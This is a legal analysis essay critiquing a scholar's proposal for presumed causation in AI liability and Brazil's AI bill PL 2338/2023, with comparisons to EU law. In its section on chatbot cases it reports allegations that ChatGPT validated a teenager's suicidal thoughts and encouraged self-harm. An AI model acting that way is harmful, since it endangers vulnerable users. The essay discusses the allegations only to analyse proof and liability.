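A generative language model builds a reply piece by piece. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and draws one, so the same question can receive different answers. Mulholland calls such systems stochastic, meaning that probability distributions govern their behaviour. She sees a structural similarity between these systems and her theory, because courts can also decide by probability. She suggests that this similarity could support a "stochastic liability" based on the technology itself.

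The likeness between a language model's probabilities and those in Mulholland's method does little to help a claimant, because the model's probabilities only concern which words will follow other words. Suppose a chatbot had a 3% chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. Once it has given that answer and the user has kept a record, the 3% no longer matters to causation. The court still has to decide whether the answer led to the injury. Mulholland's method requires a comparison of many similar people, some of whom received such answers and some of whom did not, and random sampling inside the model doesn't provide one.

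She also argues that the classical theories assume a deterministic chain of causes, which generative AI disrupts. But she derived her presumption from adequate causation because that theory works with probabilities. Randomness also doesn't make a cause especially hard to identify. If someone builds a gun that fires at random and it hits a passer-by, the cause of the wound is clear. Developers can usually remove the randomness from a language model by making it choose the most likely next piece of text every time, but it would be just as hard to establish how its words affected the reader.

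To test whether a failure was typical of the system, an expert can submit the same conversation to the same version of the model hundreds of times and count the dangerous replies, then repeat this with a safeguard switched on. The result bears on whether the product was defective. The test is possible only if the company has kept that version.

The theory works best on the bank's scoring system, because a statistician can use the files to compare refusals among similar applicants. An expert could even rerun one woman's application with a different postcode. If the system then approved it, she would have strong direct evidence and would hardly need a presumption.

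### The chatbot and the teenager's death

The first case Mulholland discusses is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and encouraged self-harm over months of conversation, and that the company neglected known risks. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, and strict product liability for defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI expressed regret and acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long conversations.

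Mulholland asks how far replies generated by sampling can count as the "cause" of an autonomous human act. The model's opacity is a smaller obstacle here than she implies, because a record of the conversations can show what the chatbot wrote even if no one can explain why. It is harder to establish whether the boy would have lived if the replies had been different.

Statistics could easily mislead a court about whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. People who are already thinking about suicide are more likely to discuss it with a chatbot, so a higher death rate among those users would not show that the chatbot increased their risk. A useful study would compare people in similar distress who used versions of the chatbot with stronger and weaker safeguards, but the company would hold most of the data.

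Further lawsuits do not supply the missing data. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the San Francisco court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, on a range of grounds. Such cases may reveal a pattern of dangerous replies, but not how many users in similar distress came to no harm, or how many would have died without a chatbot. The drug example shows that the calculation fails without a comparison group.

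A court would therefore have to rely mainly on the individual evidence: what the boy wrote before and after particular replies, whether the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help, and what else was happening in his life. This is the logical probability that Mulholland trusts less. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted similar reasoning in 2017, in a case about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. According to Facchini Neto's chapter, the court allowed national judges to infer a link without scientific proof, based on the man's earlier good health, the absence of the disease in his family and similar cases. But it ruled out an automatic presumption of causation based on any fixed set of such facts.

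If such a case came before a Brazilian court, the company would probably cite the STJ's tobacco ruling and argue that the user's own choice caused the death. Mulholland's earlier position on smokers would help the company, and her 2026 article does not address the comparison. There are good grounds to distinguish the two cases, since an adult smoker accepts a publicly known risk, while the Raine complaint concerns a minor in distress and a product that allegedly influenced the minor's choice.

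### The announcer's voice and the burden of proof

Mulholland's other case, the São Paulo voice-over artist's claim over an AI-made advertisement, poses an easier problem of proof. Even so, she argues that the artist could hardly prove by ordinary means that his recordings were in the model's training data, and that the law would need an express rule reversing or redistributing the burden of proof.

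The expert comparison that the appeal court ordered addresses another question, whether the voice in the advertisement is recognisably his. If it is, he can connect the advertisement with the injury to his rights without knowing how the developer trained the model. Many professional announcers sound alike, and a resemblance means less if the synthetic voice would match dozens of them, but an expert can measure how distinctive the match is. Mulholland says the judgment empirically confirms her thesis that the present law is insufficient. On proof, it suggests nearly the opposite, because the court found a suitable method in ordinary procedure.

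The training data would matter more in a claim against the developer, and an express rule may already cover how to prove such a claim. Article 42 of the LGPD lets a judge reverse the burden of proof, on any one of the grounds it lists, for people whose data someone has mishandled. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so the artist could ask the court to make the developer prove that it had not used his recordings. Mulholland quotes the article a few pages later but does not apply it to the artist's case.

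Article 42 allows the judge to reverse the burden of proof but does not require it. It also protects people only as data subjects, so it would not obviously help a chatbot user's family complaining about what the system said. The family would have to rely on the Consumer Code or the general procedural rule, unless Congress passes the broader reversal in the AI bill. Reversal differs from Mulholland's presumption, which needs evidence that the link is more likely than not. Reversing the burden requires no such evidence and determines who loses if doubt remains. A developer with good records can remove the doubt by disclosing them. But a chatbot company may find it as impossible to prove that its replies did not cause a suicide as the family found it to prove that they did, and the judge's decision about the burden would then settle the case.

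## What does Mulholland object to in Brazil's AI bill?

Most of Mulholland's criticism concerns Articles 35 and 36 of PL 2338/2023, which apply the Consumer Code and the Civil Code to victims' claims. They replaced a scheme that tied a company's liability to the risk its system posed, which she regards as a step backwards. Article 37, which contains the broader reversal of the burden of proof, is one of the few liability provisions in the bill that she praises.

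### Three versions of the rule

The Chamber of Deputies passed an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021. The bill required liability rules for AI to be based on fault unless a statute provided otherwise, and to take account of each company's actual role in events. Defendants remained strictly liable to consumers, but each owed only its own share of the damages.

In 2022 a committee of jurists drafted a text to replace PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills in the Senate. Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records a seminar the committee held that June. A European Commission official spoke on a panel about risk-based regulation, and later that day law professors from Madrid, Georgetown and Coimbra discussed systems of liability. The committee's draft, which became PL 2338 in 2023, made the basis of liability depend on the system's risk class.

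Article 27 of the draft required the supplier or operator of an AI system to repair in full any harm it caused, however autonomous the system was. It then set two rules:

- If the system was of high or excessive risk, the supplier and the operator were strictly liable "to the extent of their participation in the harm".
- For every other system, the court presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof in the victim's favour.

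Article 28 allowed a few defences, such as proof that the victim or a third party alone had caused the harm. Article 29 left consumer claims to the Consumer Code.

The Senate passed a different chapter in December 2024. Article 35 again leaves consumer claims to the Consumer Code, and Article 36 leaves other claims to the Civil Code and special statutes. The judge must consider the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and the nature of the parties when deciding which liability regime applies. Article 37 reverses the burden of proof. Article 38 keeps companies liable for harm they do in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority lets them test a system under supervision. Article 39 preserves the liability rules in special laws, such as those on medical and environmental harm.

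The change matters least to consumers, because the Consumer Code covers them under both texts. The refused borrower and the family of a chatbot user would probably rely on that Code whichever text became law. Of Mulholland's examples, the voice-over artist's claim against the shopkeepers' association is the one most clearly outside the Code.

### One rejection under both texts

A job applicant who sues the employer is also outside consumer law, and both texts class recruitment systems as high-risk. Suppose a logistics company screens applicants with software it bought from a developer. The software was trained on the careers of past employees and marks down anyone out of work for more than a year. It rejects a warehouse supervisor who spent fourteen months caring for a newborn, and nobody at the company reads her application.

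Under the committee draft, the job applicant would not have to prove fault. The employer would be liable even if it showed that it had chosen the software carefully and tested it every month. But she would have to prove that the software rejected her because of the gap and not, say, because she lacked a licence the job required. The draft reverses the burden of proof only in its paragraph on lower-risk systems. For help with causation, she would have to rely on existing law, which allows but does not require a judge to shift the burden.

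Under the Senate text, the judge would have to decide which regime applies. One judge might hold that automated screening is a risky activity under Article 927 of the Civil Code and impose strict liability, while another might require fault. Either way, Article 37 would probably help her, because she cannot inspect the software. The employer would then have to prove that the gap did not cause the rejection and, if liability depended on fault, that it had taken proper care.

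So the draft would help the victim more if the employer had been careful, while the Senate text would help her more if the employer could not explain its own software. Under the Senate text, this victim would gain on causation, the element Mulholland considers hardest to prove, even though Mulholland presents the change from the draft as a loss for victims.

### How strong is Article 37?

Mulholland calls Article 37 the chapter's most significant innovation. The Consumer Code already allows the burden of proof to be reversed for a consumer at a disadvantage, and Article 37 adds cases in which the way an AI system works makes proof excessively burdensome. She still finds the article incomplete, because a "mere possibility" of reversal does not replace clear criteria for how much technical difficulty is enough, and because victims who can pay for experts may fare better than those who cannot.

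The bill's wording is stronger than she suggests. It uses *inverterá* (the judge "shall reverse" the burden of proof), whereas the LGPD uses *poderá* ("may"). Once a judge finds that either condition is met, reversal is compulsory, and the victim could appeal against a refusal. The article also refers to "the requirements of civil liability", not just fault, so it covers the causal link. Her complaint about vague criteria is fair for technical difficulty, but disadvantage is enough on its own, and most individuals who sue a technology company could show it.

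A harder problem arises when the company cannot produce the proof either. Article 37 lacks the Civil Procedure Code's exception for a burden of proof that is impossible to meet, so courts would have to decide whether that exception still applies. If it does, companies with the most opaque systems might escape the reversal of the burden, but if it does not, companies could have to pay for harms their systems probably did not cause.

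She also praises Article 38 because it prevents a "zone of irresponsibility" around experiments. The Codes would probably make a company pay for harm done during a test anyway, so this article states the obvious too, but it stops a company from arguing that permission to experiment excuses the harm. Andrade and Faccio, two jurists she quotes on the precautionary principle, argue more generally that an authorisation sets a minimum duty and does not release anyone from liability.

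### Dividing the bill among several companies

An AI system may involve a developer, a firm that trained the model, an infrastructure supplier, an operator and the end user. Mulholland says the committee draft at least recognised this by making each company liable according to its contribution. She thinks the general rules on joint or individual liability were not designed for harm that emerges from such a network.

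For the rejected applicant, though, proportional liability could be worse. Suppose the court values her loss at R$50,000 and attributes 70% of it to the developer and 30% to the employer. If each owes only its share, she must collect R$35,000 from the developer and R$15,000 from the employer. If the developer is bankrupt, or is abroad with no assets in Brazil, she may recover only the employer's R$15,000. The Senate text would refer her case to the Civil Code, and Article 942 of the Code makes those who cause a harm together jointly liable. She could then collect the whole R$50,000 from the employer, which would have to pursue the developer for its share.

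Assigning proportional shares of liability also requires evidence of how much the developer's design and the employer's old personnel records each contributed to the rejection. The applicant is badly placed to provide it.

The draft's rule can be defended, since it would be harsh to make a cloud provider that contributed 2% pay everything because the other defendants had no money. The draft also begins by requiring full repair, so a judge might read the words about participation as governing only how the companies divide the cost among themselves. That reading is strained, because the sentence describes how the supplier and operator answer for the harm. But without that reading, Mulholland's preference for proportional shares conflicts with her commitment to full compensation.

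Naming suppliers in the statute has some value. At the 2022 seminar recorded by the Senado Federal, the data-protection lawyer Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna described a Hungarian case about software that claimed to detect callers' emotions from recordings. The regulator fined the company that used the software €650,000, but the company that created it faced no consequences. Although that case involved a fine rather than compensation, a victim could similarly be unable to recover from the developer if the law made only the user liable. Joint liability addresses this problem as well as proportional liability does, provided that the developer counts as one of those who caused the harm.

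### Should judges build the rules?

In her closing criticism, titled "why say the obvious?", Mulholland objects that Articles 35 and 36 are redundant. They require courts to apply the Consumer Code to consumer relations and the Civil Code to civil ones. She is right, because the same Codes would still apply if Congress deleted both articles.

The list of criteria in Article 36, by contrast, is new. The committee draft made a system's autonomy irrelevant, whereas the Senate text requires the judge to weigh it, without specifying which way it counts. The applicant could argue that an autonomous system calls for strict liability because nobody's fault will ever be discovered. The employer could answer that it should not pay for what it could not control. Mulholland objects that judges will have to settle the liability regime case by case and may contradict one another. This is her best criticism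 of the text, though it fits poorly with the charge that the bill merely repeats existing law.

She also writes that the Senate abandoned the logic of risk management, although she concedes earlier in the article that it kept risk as a criterion in an unsystematic form. The earlier statement is closer to the wording of the Senate text. When a statute calls a system high-risk, a judge will find it awkward to hold that using the system creates no special risk under Article 927. Courts might therefore apply strict liability to many high-risk systems indirectly, through Article 927, but the Senate text does not guarantee this.

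In a 2019 passage that Mulholland quotes, Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva give the best defence of leaving the matter to judges, although they were not writing about this bill. They expect existing rules, read in light of the legal order's values, to answer most new questions. A court could then decide the rejected applicant's claim without an AI statute, by reading the risk clause of Article 927 together with the constitutional guarantee of equality and the LGPD's ban on discriminatory processing.

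The STJ's 2014 ruling on credit scoring supports them, because it gave lower courts common rules for an automated system. But it came after thousands of consumers had sued, and until then the outcome could vary from court to court. Less common harms may never bring so many cases to the STJ. The court also does not re-examine evidence, so it might treat how risky a particular system is as a question of fact and leave conflicting judgments in place.

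The two sides are closer than the quotation suggests. Tepedino and da Guia Silva allow for new legislation where it is indispensable, and Mulholland accepts that special legislation is not always better than general law. She says an AI law must address causation, liability among several companies, and prevention. Article 37 already goes beyond existing law on causation, and the Civil Code has a rule that favours the victim when several companies are involved. Her case for a special regime therefore depends heavily on prevention.

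Congress may also change the general law to which Article 36 refers. PL 4/2025, a bill to reform the Civil Code that reached the Senate in January 2025, would extend strict liability to activities that create a "special and differentiated" risk even if they are not essentially dangerous. The bill would make it easier to argue that strict liability applies to hiring or credit software. Its criteria for assessing risk include technical evidence, common experience and statistics, which Mulholland favours for proving causation.

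### Prevention and economic interests

Mulholland argues that the committee draft gave companies a reason to act before anyone was hurt. To avoid or reduce their liability, they would have to assess risks, document decisions and take preventive measures. The Senate instead referred to the general Codes, which she says reduced civil liability to repairing harm after the event.

This argument works well for the draft's lower-risk systems, because a company that must disprove its own fault needs records of what it tested and when. For high-risk systems, liability is strict and good records are no defence, so the incentive comes from the cost of compensation instead. If an audit costs R$200,000 and prevents ten awards of R$50,000, the company saves R$300,000. That saving depends on victims suing, which they seldom do over the small, scattered injuries that Mulholland considers typical of AI.

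Linking liability to risk class also gives a company a reason to resist the high-risk label. According to Mulholland, the draft allowed reclassification based on technical assessments by the companies themselves or the regulator. A developer facing strict liability would have more at stake in its own assessment, so the regulator would have to check it more closely.

The Senate text still tries to prevent harm by sorting systems by risk, requiring an impact assessment for high-risk ones and allowing fines of up to R$50 million per violation. But it removed the automatic link between a system's risk class and the duty to compensate. Whether that weakens prevention depends on how well the regulator performs, and private claims would be a useful backup if it performed badly.

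Mulholland argues that the change suits economic interests opposed to stricter liability, and she invokes regulatory capture, the theory that an industry can influence the rules meant to control it. Companies that use high-risk systems outside consumer relations would indeed benefit from the removal of automatic strict liability. But she infers the motive from the effect, and cites no amendment, lobbying record or statement by a senator. Article 37 is also hard to explain as a favour to industry. She gives the legislators' reason as a wish to preserve the continuity of Brazilian law, and she finds that caution understandable even though she thinks it may fail.

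### The European comparison

Mulholland contrasts Brazil's course with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which she says adopts exactly the risk classification that the committee draft had incorporated. But the Act's risk classes determine what companies must do before and while they sell or use a system, and authorities enforce those duties with fines. The Act is not a liability law, so classifying a system as high-risk does not make anyone strictly liable to a victim. The Senate text also classifies systems by risk and leaves compensation to other laws, so in that respect it is close to the European model.

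The committee draft more closely resembles the European Parliament's October 2020 proposal, which the EU never adopted. Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, presumed fault for other operators, and joint liability where there were several operators. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive was milder. It kept fault-based liability but would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

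The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes liability without fault for defects. A court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The company can rebut either presumption.

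This directive would support Mulholland's argument better than the AI Act does. Like her theory of presumed causation, it requires the victim to establish some probability first, which Article 37 does not. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it could help the family of a chatbot user but would not compensate someone for a lost job or loan.

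### Where the bill stands

The Chamber of Deputies can still change the liability chapter. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote in the second week of June. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

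An advisory council of Congress debated the bill on 3 August, during the campaign. The topics included payment for journalists and others whose work AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, as PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) shows.

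By early December there was no sign of a vote or a new text. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on the 23rd. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, lists the 2027 budget as a main priority and reports that deputies fast-tracked sixteen bills that day, including one on taxing data-centre services. A newly elected Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027. PL 2338 should carry over, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that began in the Senate. If deputies amend the liability chapter, the bill will return to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own text.
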